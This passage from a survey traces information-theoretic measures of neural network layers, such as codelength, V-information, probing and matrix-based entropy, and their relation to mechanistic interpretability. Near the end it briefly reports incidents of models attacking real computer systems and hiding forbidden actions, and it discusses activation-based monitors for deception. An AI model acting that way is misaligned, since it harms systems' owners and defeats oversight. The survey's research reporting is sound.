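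On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones in eight of the ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried. Accuracy ranks the two tasks correctly by mutual information in these cases, although Voita and Titov call it "wrong". A fixed word vector completely determines the word's random tag, but not always its real tag, which can depend on the context. Codelength gives the opposite ranking because it also includes the bits needed to learn thousands of arbitrary tags.

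Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed was enough to reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but for real tags layer 1 had the shorter code in all ten probe settings. Codelength still depends on the probe, though. For random tags on layer 2, the online code ranged from 696 to 1,016 kilobits across the settings.

A second comparison was between ELMo with its trained weights and ELMo with random weights above layer 0. For parts of speech on a larger data set, accuracy on layer 1 was 97.8% with the trained weights and 95.7% with the random ones, while the codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The online and variational codes mostly agreed across seven tasks. But for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online codelength was shorter for the trained layer 2 than for the random one, while the variational codelength was slightly shorter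 for the random one.

### Codelength and the size of the data set

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) objects that codelength grows without limit as the data set grows, unless the representation determines the label completely. The ranking of two representations can therefore depend on the number of labels collected. Suppose a probe on one layer takes 100 bits to learn and then 0.2 bits per label, while a probe on another layer takes 1,100 bits to learn and then 0.1 bits per label. The first layer has the shorter code until the data set reaches 10,000 labels, after which the second does.

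Surplus description length removes the dependence on data set size by fixing a target loss and counting only the bits above it over an endless stream of labels. With a target of 0.1 bits, it is 1,100 bits for the second layer and infinite for the first, which never reaches the target. The result still depends on the target chosen.

### V-information

Codelength measures how easily a probe learns to read a representation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, left learning aside and asked how much a reader with limited means could extract at best. They describe the reader by a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The V-entropy of the label given the activations is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can achieve:

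H_V(Y|T) = inf E[−log₂ f(y|t)], over all f in V

(The infimum, inf, is the lowest value that the predictors reach or come arbitrarily close to.) H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that do not see the activations. The difference is the V-information, or usable information:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

V must also allow the reader to ignore the activations, for example by setting every weight on them to zero. The activations then cannot make the best prediction worse, so V-information is never negative.

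Mutual information is the special case in which V contains every possible predictor. Such a V includes the true probabilities, which give the lowest possible cross-entropy, so H_V(Y|T) = H(Y|T). Likewise, H_V(Y) = H(Y), so H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T) = I(T;Y). For a smaller V, any excess of H_V(Y|T) over H(Y|T) is uncertainty that comes from the limits of the predictors in V.

An opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them. But their V-information about the plans is close to zero for a reader who has only ordinary language-processing methods and no key. Decryption lets the same reader learn the plans, although it adds no Shannon information.

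The data processing inequality fails here because it assumes that the reader can apply any function to the data. If a predictor f works well on the processed data g(t), an unlimited reader of the raw data t can apply g and then f, so processing gives no advantage. A limited reader may be unable to apply g. The inequality still holds for g if V contains the combination of g with each predictor in V. Linear predictors, for example, gain nothing from a linear layer but can gain from a nonlinear one.

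V-information is also asymmetric. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes quickly but has no known fast way to recover them from the product, so the primes contain more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

When V is simple enough, estimates of V-information have an accuracy guarantee that estimates of mutual information lack. For linear predictors with bounded weights and data, Xu and colleagues proved that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. They also used V-information to put video frames of moving digits back in order. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so it could not be used to order them. V-information with a neural network as the predictor still recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

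### A linear reader of the XOR network

The earlier comparison of linear probes on the XOR network is an example of V-information. Here V is the set of linear classifiers of two values, which turn a weighted sum s into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the label is 1.

From the raw input, the sum is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Whatever the weights,

s(01) + s(10) = s(00) + s(11)

Good predictions need the two sums on the left to be high, because their label is 1, and the two on the right to be low. This is impossible on average, because the two sides are equal and raising the total on the left raises the total on the right by the same amount. The cross-entropy is a convex function of the sums, so it is lowest when all four are zero and every prediction is fifty-fifty. H_V(Y|X) is therefore 1 bit, the same as without the input, and the linear V-information of the raw input about XOR is 0 bits.

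From the hidden layer, the reader can use s = a(OR − AND − ½). This gives 0.55 bits with a = 2 and 0.99 bits with a = 10, and approaches the full 1 bit as a grows.

| Property | Mutual information, input | Mutual information, layer | Linear V-information, input | Linear V-information, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of the bits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First input bit | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The layer adds one bit of usable information about XOR but removes half a bit about the first input bit. Processing therefore makes a representation more usable only for particular properties and a particular reader.

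### What a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers usually compare a probe's score on a layer with its score on a simpler baseline, such as fixed word vectors. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Conditional probing* that this comparison can miss what the layer adds to the baseline.

In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt gives an example of a sentence that uses "record" as both a noun and a verb. A probe on the baseline, fixed word vectors, gives both uses the same tag, so it tags only 75% of the sentence's words correctly. Another representation encodes the tag only when a word is used in an unusual way, and a probe on it tags 25% correctly. The ordinary comparison of accuracy puts this representation 50 points below the baseline, although it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

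Conditional probing gives the second probe both representations together. In the example, it then tags every word correctly, a gain of 25 points. With cross-entropy as the score and B as the baseline, the gain estimates conditional V-information:

I_V(T→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,T)

For an unlimited reader, this measure equals the ordinary difference whenever the baseline can be computed from the layer, as in Pimentel and colleagues' gain. A linear reader may be unable to compute the baseline, so the two measures can differ.

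Hewitt and colleagues used the method to settle a question that Hewitt and Liang had left open, whether ELMo's first layer is better for parts of speech only because it gives easier access to the word itself. They used linear probes, with layer 0 as the baseline:

| Property | Ordinary difference, layers 1 and 2 | Conditional, layers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 and 0.16 bits | 0.22 and 0.20 bits |
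| Grammatical relation | 0.99 and 0.81 | 1.00 and 0.87 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 0.24 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.24 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.18 and 0.13 | 0.17 and 0.13 |

For parts of speech, access to the word explained about half of the first layer's advantage. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, the ordinary comparison suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that the later layers mainly lose what the fixed word vectors already provide, while information from context stays accessible much deeper in the network.

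### Is the choice of predictors arbitrary?

V-information depends on which set of predictors the researcher chooses. For example, the raw XOR input has 0 bits of usable information for a linear predictor and 1 bit for a predictor with two hidden units, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

Xu and colleagues answer that V-information makes its assumptions explicit, "as a feature instead of a bug". Estimates of mutual information also depend on assumptions, such as those behind the bin width or the critic's design, but people report them as if they did not. This is a fair point about honesty, but it does not help anyone choose which assumptions to make.

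Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of predictor family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. One earlier hypothesis was that the distance between two words in a sentence's syntax tree corresponds to the squared distance between their vectors after a linear transformation. Successful prediction with a smaller family reveals more about the encoding, but failure reveals less, because the information may be present in another form.

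Voita and Titov expected the choice of probe to matter less with codelength, because a probe's complexity adds to the codelength. Their results for real tags support this. But Hewitt and colleagues reply that researchers using codelength must still choose a family of probes and a rule for counting complexity.

Sometimes the network's architecture makes one reader a natural choice, such as a linear probe for the last hidden layer of an image classifier. For a middle layer, the actual reader is the rest of the network, which is far more powerful than a linear probe. The choice of reader matters when a low score is taken to mean that information is absent. Developers sometimes train a representation to hide race or gender from a particular kind of classifier, and Xu and colleagues found that other kinds could often still extract that information.

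No choice of predictors can show that the network uses the information. Hewitt accepts this but argues that easily extracted information still matters because other people will adapt the network to new tasks.

### Comparing representations

V-information can also compare two representations, with one as the input and the other as the property to predict. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) measures how much of the variance in each representation a reader can predict from the other, and takes the lower figure as their similarity. In the XOR network, a reader can predict the XOR bit perfectly from the hidden layer, but can predict only a third of the hidden layer's variance from the XOR bit, so their similarity is ⅓.

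Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers. Similarity was lowest when the reader could only rotate one representation to match the other, higher when it could also rescale it, and highest when it could use any linear map plus a constant. In fully connected networks, CKA and RSA, two popular similarity measures usually described as geometric, closely tracked the scores for a reader that can rotate and rescale (R² of 0.94 and 0.91). Researchers who use either measure are therefore in effect choosing a reader too, perhaps without realising it. Almudévar and Ortega call the choice of reader a "design freedom". They did not test transformers.

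A separate test connected one network's early layers to another's later layers through a small trained adapter. Very similar representations could almost always replace each other, but quite different ones often could too, since a task may need only a small part of what each layer encodes.

### Judging explanations by their codelength

A highlight explanation marks the words in a prompt that supposedly led to a language model's answer. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested such explanations on questions where a passage in the prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training. They gave a probe the five highest highlight scores and measured the online codelength of labels for whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory. They also estimated mutual information, but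 considered the estimate prone to overfitting.

Both measures showed similar trends. When the passage directly contradicted the model's memory, highlights made by removing words one at a time and observing the effect typically reduced the uncertainty by about 20%. Highlights based on the attention heads that contributed most to the answer reduced it by about 17%. Highlights from two widely used methods, one based on gradients and one on attention in the last layer, reduced it by about 9%. Even the larger reductions are modest, and they measure what a probe can learn from five numbers, which may be more than a person would notice.

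Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply description length to explanations of a network's mechanism. They add the length of the explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover what the network does. "It is a mathematical function" is short but leaves everything to the corrections, while a list of all the weights needs no corrections but explains nothing. They propose looking for the shortest explanation that keeps the error within a set limit. An explanation's length depends on the reader's language and background knowledge, so the measure still depends on a choice of reader. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

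### Epiplexity

AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the training algorithm fit in a short program, so in principle they determine everything the network learned. To measure what such a system gains by computing, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combines a two-part code with a reader that has limited computing power. It applies the resulting measure to data sets instead of layers.

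Their reader may use any program P that assigns probabilities to the data X within a time limit. The best program minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that the reader can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random.

A string of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has nearly the same values for both, although its Shannon entropy is only that of the generator's short seed.

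Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and, in their simplest method, measure the area under the loss curve above the final loss. Voita and Titov subtracted the final loss in the same way to estimate the description length of a probe. A large value counts against a layer because the probe had to learn a lot to read it, but for a data set it means there was a lot to learn.

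They tested the measure on rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that change step by step according to the states of neighbouring cells. Language models had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models learned the pattern quickly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, which gave high entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short, but the data they produce differ greatly in how much there is to learn.

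The order of the data also affects epiplexity. When chess records listed the moves before the final position, a model could compute the position by following the moves. When the position came first, the model had to infer moves that could have led to it. Loss was higher in this order, and so was epiplexity if the model had enough computing power, although Shannon information is the same in both orders.

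The estimates are rough. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the online code covers the data and the trained network together, and that it is still unclear how to determine the network's share. Finzi and colleagues also have a stricter method, in which a second network learns from the first, but it is two to ten times slower. The simpler method typically gives estimates several times larger, although the two usually rank data sets in a similar order. Epiplexity also changes with the computing budget, and Finzi and colleagues caution that a high value does not guarantee that what a model learned will be useful for a particular task.

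## Mechanistic interpretability and what it took from the earlier work, from 2020

Usable information and codelength describe a layer by what some reader could predict from it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) instead studied what each neuron in an image-recognition network responds to, and how the weights build that response from neurons in the previous layer. Their research programme rests on three claims. The first is that networks contain meaningful features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as the front of a car. The second is that the weights connect these features into circuits that a person can understand. The third, which they call universality, is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

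The XOR network contains a small circuit of this kind. Its output unit computes "OR but not AND", with weights of +1 and −1 and a threshold of ½. Knowing that the layer carries 1.5 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the label is not enough to identify this circuit.

Universality is compatible with separately trained networks having almost uncorrelated weights, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby gave as the reason that single neurons mean practically nothing. Swapping the OR and AND units along with their connections produces a network with the same two features and the same circuit, but its weights no longer match the original's position by position.

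*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer. In its narrow technical sense, the term means research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network. The paper's example is a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Certain attention heads locate an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it. This definition excludes work that only describes the structure of a representation or correlates activations with inputs and outputs, including work based on mutual information, codelength or ordinary probes. Many researchers now use the term more broadly for any study of a model's weights or activations, which includes all of the earlier work.

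### More features than neurons

Researchers in the circuits programme soon found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied in small models in 2022. On this account, a network can represent more features than it has neurons because each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and these directions can overlap.

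Two neurons are enough to show how this can work. Suppose a layer of two linear units has to represent three features, A, B and C, each of which is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others. The layer gives them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation vector t is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, a later unit multiplies t by that feature's direction and applies ReLU. If only A is present, the products are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, and ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is too low for A and B. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is 0. But at most one feature is present in 97% of inputs, so errors are rare. However, neither neuron has a single meaning. The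 second, for example, rises with B and falls with C.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a second network that learns to reproduce the activations t from a larger set of units z, most of which stay at zero for any given input. A common version minimises

‖t − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where each column of D is a direction and λ sets the penalty on activity. In the example, the hope is that three units settle on the directions of A, B and C. The researcher then studies these units in place of the original neurons.

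### Why bits could not answer the new question

The two neurons carry 1.40 of the 1.41 bits of entropy in the three features. Rotating the three directions by any angle leaves the mutual information at 1.40 bits, but a different feature may then line up with the first neuron. Moving the seven possible activation vectors to seven arbitrary points also leaves it at 1.40 bits, although the features then no longer have directions. Mutual information therefore cannot identify the directions that a sparse autoencoder is trained to find.

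It also ignores the format that the next layer depends on. If we exchange two of the hidden layer's patterns in the XOR network, so that inputs 01 and 10 switch on both units and input 11 switches on only the first, the layer still carries 1.5 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label. A newly trained linear probe can still read the label perfectly, so even the linear V-information is unchanged. But the output unit, which keeps its old weights, now gives the right answer for only one of the four inputs. Any measure that lets the decoder adapt to the representation will miss this damage, because the network's own next layer cannot adapt without further training.

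A layer may also contain information that the network never uses. If the original XOR network had a third hidden unit that copied the first input bit, and that unit's connection to the output had a weight of zero, the layer would contain all 2 bits of information about the input. A probe could then read the first bit without error, even though setting the third unit to zero would not change any output.

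### Removing what a probe has found

It takes an experiment to find out whether a layer in a real network uses the information a probe can read from it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties from BERT's representations and checked whether the model became worse at predicting words.

They first trained a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the activation vector h. If the classifier relies on a single direction w of length 1, the cleaned vector is

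h′ = h − (w · h) w

which has no component along w. A second classifier may still find the property along other directions, so they trained another on the cleaned vectors, removed its directions too, and went on until no linear classifier did more than about one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. For parts of speech with 12 tags, this took 22 rounds of 12 directions each.

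Removing that much of a vector could harm the model whatever the directions contain. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. The results for BERT's last layer, in per cent, were:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
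| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Before any removal, the model predicted about 94% of the words correctly, mostly by passing them on from the input, where it could see them. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information slightly improved the model's word predictions. Parts of speech clearly mattered, since removing the 12 tags lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than five.

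The evidence about grammatical relations is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing up to 738 directions can leave as few as 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. In another test, they gave the model back the correct label and retrained its output step. This restored word prediction fully for the 12 tags but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also erased other information.

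Across the six properties, probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction were almost uncorrelated (0.085). Six properties are too few to establish much about a correlation, and the result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a good probe score does not imply that the model uses the property. Linear removal also suits the last layer particularly well, because the next step multiplies the vector by a matrix and can use only linearly available information, whereas earlier layers feed into nonlinear ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, so the model had largely recovered the property from what was left.

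The results changed again when they hid the word to be predicted, as BERT's training does. The model then got 57% of words right, but only 33% after they removed the 12 tags. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In the examples they inspected, the model's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "a" to "final". Removing the tags did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. A probe could read the tags accurately only towards the end of the model, so anyone using one to find the most important layer would have overlooked layer 3.

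### Which parts had descendants

Saphra and Wiegreffe's history suggests that mechanistic interpretability developed less directly from the earlier measurements than the word "precursor" implies. From 2016, researchers in natural language processing studied the insides of language models with probes, attention maps and experiments on single neurons. The mechanistic community began in computer vision, where its approach was new, and moved to language models in 2021. Many of its members came from outside the field because they worried about the dangers of advanced AI, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. They often did not know the earlier work on language.

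Mechanistic interpretability researchers sometimes reinvented earlier methods. Activation patching, for example, replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input to see what changes. A popular guide from 2022 attributed the technique to a paper from that year, but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. A method can therefore resemble an older one without being based on it, so each supposed link needs its own evidence.

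The evidence of borrowing from earlier work is strongest for probes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability and that researchers now often classify it as a mechanistic method. The logit lens, which is popular in the newer field, takes the step that turns a language model's final state into word predictions and applies it to earlier layers. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat it as a kind of probe. It needs no training because the model already contains that step, but critics say that it gives a largely incomplete causal explanation.

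The objections to probes carried over too. Saphra and Wiegreffe count sparse autoencoders as probes without labels and say they lack causal grounding in the same way. Proposals to check the autoencoders' units by intervention repeat what Elazar and colleagues did for labelled properties. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. (In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found a response.) Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, much as Hewitt and Liang tested probes against random tags. But mechanistic interpretability researchers mainly took the classifier and its controls from probing, not mutual information,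 which Alain and Bengio had rejected from the start.

Barez and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning, beginning with Olshausen and Field in 1996. Sparse coding describes each input with a few active units from a large set, which is close to Barlow's speculation that a few active neurons might represent a whole scene. This work came from neuroscience and signal processing, and information-theoretic measurements of trained networks played little part in it. Kamimura's entropy penalty of 1993 had a similar aim, but neither history mentions him. Sparse autoencoders are usually trained to minimize a reconstruction error and a penalty on activity, with no entropy or mutual information term.

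Description length returned in 2024, when Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed using it to choose between sparse autoencoders. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 units, of which 20 are active for each activation vector. Stating which 20 are active takes about 219 bits, and giving their values at 8 bits each takes another 160, for a total of 379 bits. Doubling the number of units adds about 20 bits, because identifying each active unit takes one more bit. The larger autoencoder therefore gives a shorter description only if it reaches the same accuracy with at least two fewer active units. Without counting these bits, one could keep splitting units into narrower ones and treat each split as progress. Voita and Titov's codelength measured the bits needed to encode labels, not activations. Both methods use the minimum description length principle, which dates from the 1970s, so their resemblance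 alone does not show that one led to the other.

Researchers now use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure the effect of interventions. Elazar and colleagues calculated it between BERT's word probabilities before and after removing information about a linguistic property, which captures changes in the whole distribution as well as in the top answer. The divergence was 3.21 when they removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags and 0.36 when they removed random directions. For the start of a phrase, it was 0.01 in both cases. The network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, so the divergence can be calculated exactly for each input, without the estimation problems of hidden layers. This is probably the most successful use of an information measure in mechanistic interpretability, but the formula was standard in statistics long before anyone applied it to hidden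 layers.

The information plane has had little visible influence on mechanistic interpretability. It appears neither in Saphra and Wiegreffe's history nor in the one by Barez and colleagues, though the latter goes back to the 1960s. Omission from two histories is weak evidence of no influence, however, and some earlier researchers later worked with Saphra. Shwartz-Ziv, who had worked on the information plane, and Leavitt, who had worked on class-selective neurons, joined her in a 2024 study of how language models acquire syntax during training. Mechanistic researchers also look for sudden changes during training, but they usually want to know which component appeared at that moment, which can't be determined from a layer's position on the information plane.

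### Two discussions among alignment researchers

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, tried to use mutual information in mechanistic work. In one attempt, John Wentworth ran a research sprint in SERI MATS, an alignment training programme, and asked teams to make an intuitive argument precise. According to the argument, a network that stores its training data in compressed form needs fewer weights to store it. More weights can then vary without raising the error, so more settings of the weights work equally well, and training is more likely to find one of them.

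A team of three took up part of this problem: when do two networks with different weights do the same thing internally? They trained small networks on strings of five bits. Some had to return the first bit, and others had to return a random bit that was fixed in advance for each string. For a layer S in one network and a layer T in another, they calculated

I(S;T) / H(S,T)

which is 1 when each layer's activations determine the other's. They averaged this ratio over all pairs of layers to compare whole networks. They expected more similarity among the networks with random labels, because these had little choice but to memorise a table, whereas there are many ways to copy a bit.

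The networks that copied a bit seemed able to discard more information about the input, and the lowest values of shared information were slightly higher for the networks with random labels. The team found the plots hard to interpret. They took the results as evidence against their theory, but as stronger evidence that they had designed the experiment badly, because it used only loose proxies for both the theory and the predicted result. Comparing a network with itself did not even produce the highest average.

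A more basic problem is that the ratio can't distinguish between layers that keep all 32 possible strings apart. Each such layer has 5 bits of entropy, and any two determine each other, so their ratio is 5/5 = 1, even if one belongs to a network that copies a bit and the other to a network that memorises a table. Values below 1 depend on which strings a layer merges, and the team had to choose how close two activation vectors must be to count as the same. Towards the end they turned to comparing which neurons respond to which inputs and began training networks on XOR to do this, but they had trained only two when time ran out.

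The second discussion began when someone asked on an online forum about the right way to think about information in a network that is deterministic and sometimes reversible. The questioner knew the usual answers, such as added noise and V-information, but found them too dependent on arbitrary choices. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, cannot be computed in general.

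One respondent asked for a precise statement of which variables the information connects and what the observer already knows. Another proposed treating the weights as random, since training from different starting points produces different weights. Under suitable assumptions this makes the quantities finite, but they then describe the range of networks that training could produce rather than one trained network. A third reply described storing every number with N bits and counting the extra bits needed to reconstruct the input exactly from a layer. The writer suspected that this count grows in proportion to N, and objected that it treats the millionth digit as being as important as the first. Sorting the inputs into a fixed number of groups avoids this problem but brings back arbitrary bins.

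Someone else suggested following a language model's activations from token to token and measuring how much information past activations carry about future ones. The text itself is then a definite source of randomness. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues later measured something similar between attention heads. The questioner came to accept that noise and binning capture something real, but still considered the choice of bins ad hoc. The participants did not agree on a measure, and their objections were much the same as those Saxe and Goldfeld raised in 2018.

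### Doubts about the mechanistic programme

By December 2025, mechanistic interpretability had also run into difficulties. That month, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now tries to solve problems that bear directly on AI safety and measures its progress by experiment.

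In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, questioned superposition itself in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and Olah misread their original example, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now finds that no later neuron reads that combination. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he found that 99% to 100% of them were. With fewer neurons, the network covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

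He preliminarily estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, counting positive and negative activations separately. He acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as a single job. In his account, many neurons appear to mix jobs because what they detect grew gradually during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also finds that neurons in language models are active in few cases, easy to describe briefly, and predictable.

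Not everyone accepts this. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Both sides could be right about different things, since describing what makes a neuron fire is still some way from explaining how billions of weights produce an answer.

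Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey reported that the team had substantially shifted its priorities over the past year, towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while the need for partial answers had grown. Models now solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss what matters. Investigators of recent incidents, in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, also wanted to know what the model had been "thinking" when it acted.

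The team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. Whether a model uses the information it encodes matters less for monitoring than for explanation. A signal that reliably accompanies deception is helpful even if the model never uses it, although it may stop working if training changes the model. Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

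## Entropy measured across the layers of language models

While mechanistic researchers studied the components of language models, others continued to measure whole layers. Since 2024, several groups have done this with matrix-based entropy, which works without binning activations or training a probe. Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe proposed it in 2014 as an entropy calculated directly from samples. Yu and colleagues later used it to estimate mutual information in convolutional networks, with images as the samples. For a language model, the samples are usually the tokens of a single prompt.

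### From token vectors to bits

For a prompt of N tokens, the calculation at one layer goes as follows.

1. Take the dot product of every pair of token vectors and arrange the results in an N × N similarity matrix. Its diagonal contains the squared length of each vector.
2. Divide the matrix by its trace, which is the sum of the diagonal, so that the new diagonal adds up to 1.
3. Compute the eigenvalues μᵢ. They are never negative and also add up to 1. Each one is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions.
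4. Treat these shares as probabilities and compute their entropy:

S = −Σ μᵢ log₂ μᵢ

Some examples with four token vectors:

| Vectors | Eigenvalues | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, equal length | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 bits |
| Identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
| Same direction, lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
| Perpendicular, one ten times as long as the others | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 bits |

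Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly the vectors spread over different directions. Stretching one axis tenfold turns the first row into the last. This re-coding is invertible, so it does not change the layer's mutual information with anything else, but it lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 0.24 bits. In the third row the entropy is zero, even though the lengths of the vectors distinguish the four tokens. The entropy also does not measure information about a particular property, such as part of speech, since it would stay the same if a noun and a verb in the prompt exchanged vectors.

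### The valley in the middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues, including Shwartz-Ziv, (2025) applied the measure to language models of several designs. They first tested how useful each layer's output is as an embedding, a vector that represents a whole text. The models included decoder-only transformers (Pythia and Llama 3), BERT, and Mamba, which processes text with a running state instead of attention. The 32 tasks included classifying texts, clustering them and judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

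Skean and colleagues then measured the entropy of each layer on Wikipedia text. In Pythia, it fell sharply towards the middle layers and then rose again. This "compression valley" appears across layers, unlike the compression in the 2017 experiments, which happened during training. But the valley also deepened during training, and it was deeper in larger Pythia models. Skean and colleagues suggested that the middle layers discard noise while keeping what matters, and that this makes them good embeddings. An earlier study, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), had found a correlation of −0.43 between a layer's entropy and its performance on a broad knowledge test in Llama3-8B. This correlation is moderate and is based on about thirty layers, and neighbouring layers are not independent.

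Results from other architectures count against this explanation. BERT's entropy stayed high in all layers and Mamba's curve was much flatter than Pythia's, yet their intermediate layers also beat the last one, so strong middle layers don't require a deep valley. Skean and colleagues attribute the valley to training on next-token prediction, partly because of their results with image transformers. The only one they tested that predicts the next image patch also had a valley, while four others got steadily better towards the last layer. But Mamba was also trained on next-token prediction, so the training objective cannot be the whole cause.

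*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) offers a more specific cause. In the six models it examines, entropy drops mainly because the vector of the marker that opens the text becomes extremely long in the middle layers. As the last row of the table above shows, a single very long vector takes up almost all of the total squared length, which lowers entropy even if the other vectors remain as spread out as before. This also fits a finding by Skean and colleagues that the outputs of attention and other components showed only mild compression, while the large drop appeared in the running total to which each layer adds its output.

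The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that every layer of a decoder-only model carries the same amount of information about the prompt, so the valley is not a loss of that information. Skean and colleagues present the matrix-based entropy across a set of prompts as an upper limit on mutual information, but their proof is for Shannon entropy, which they only call analogous to matrix-based entropy. If the vectors in the third row of the table stood for four equally likely prompts, they would carry 2 bits of information about the prompt, but their matrix-based entropy would be zero.

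### Low entropy without good embeddings

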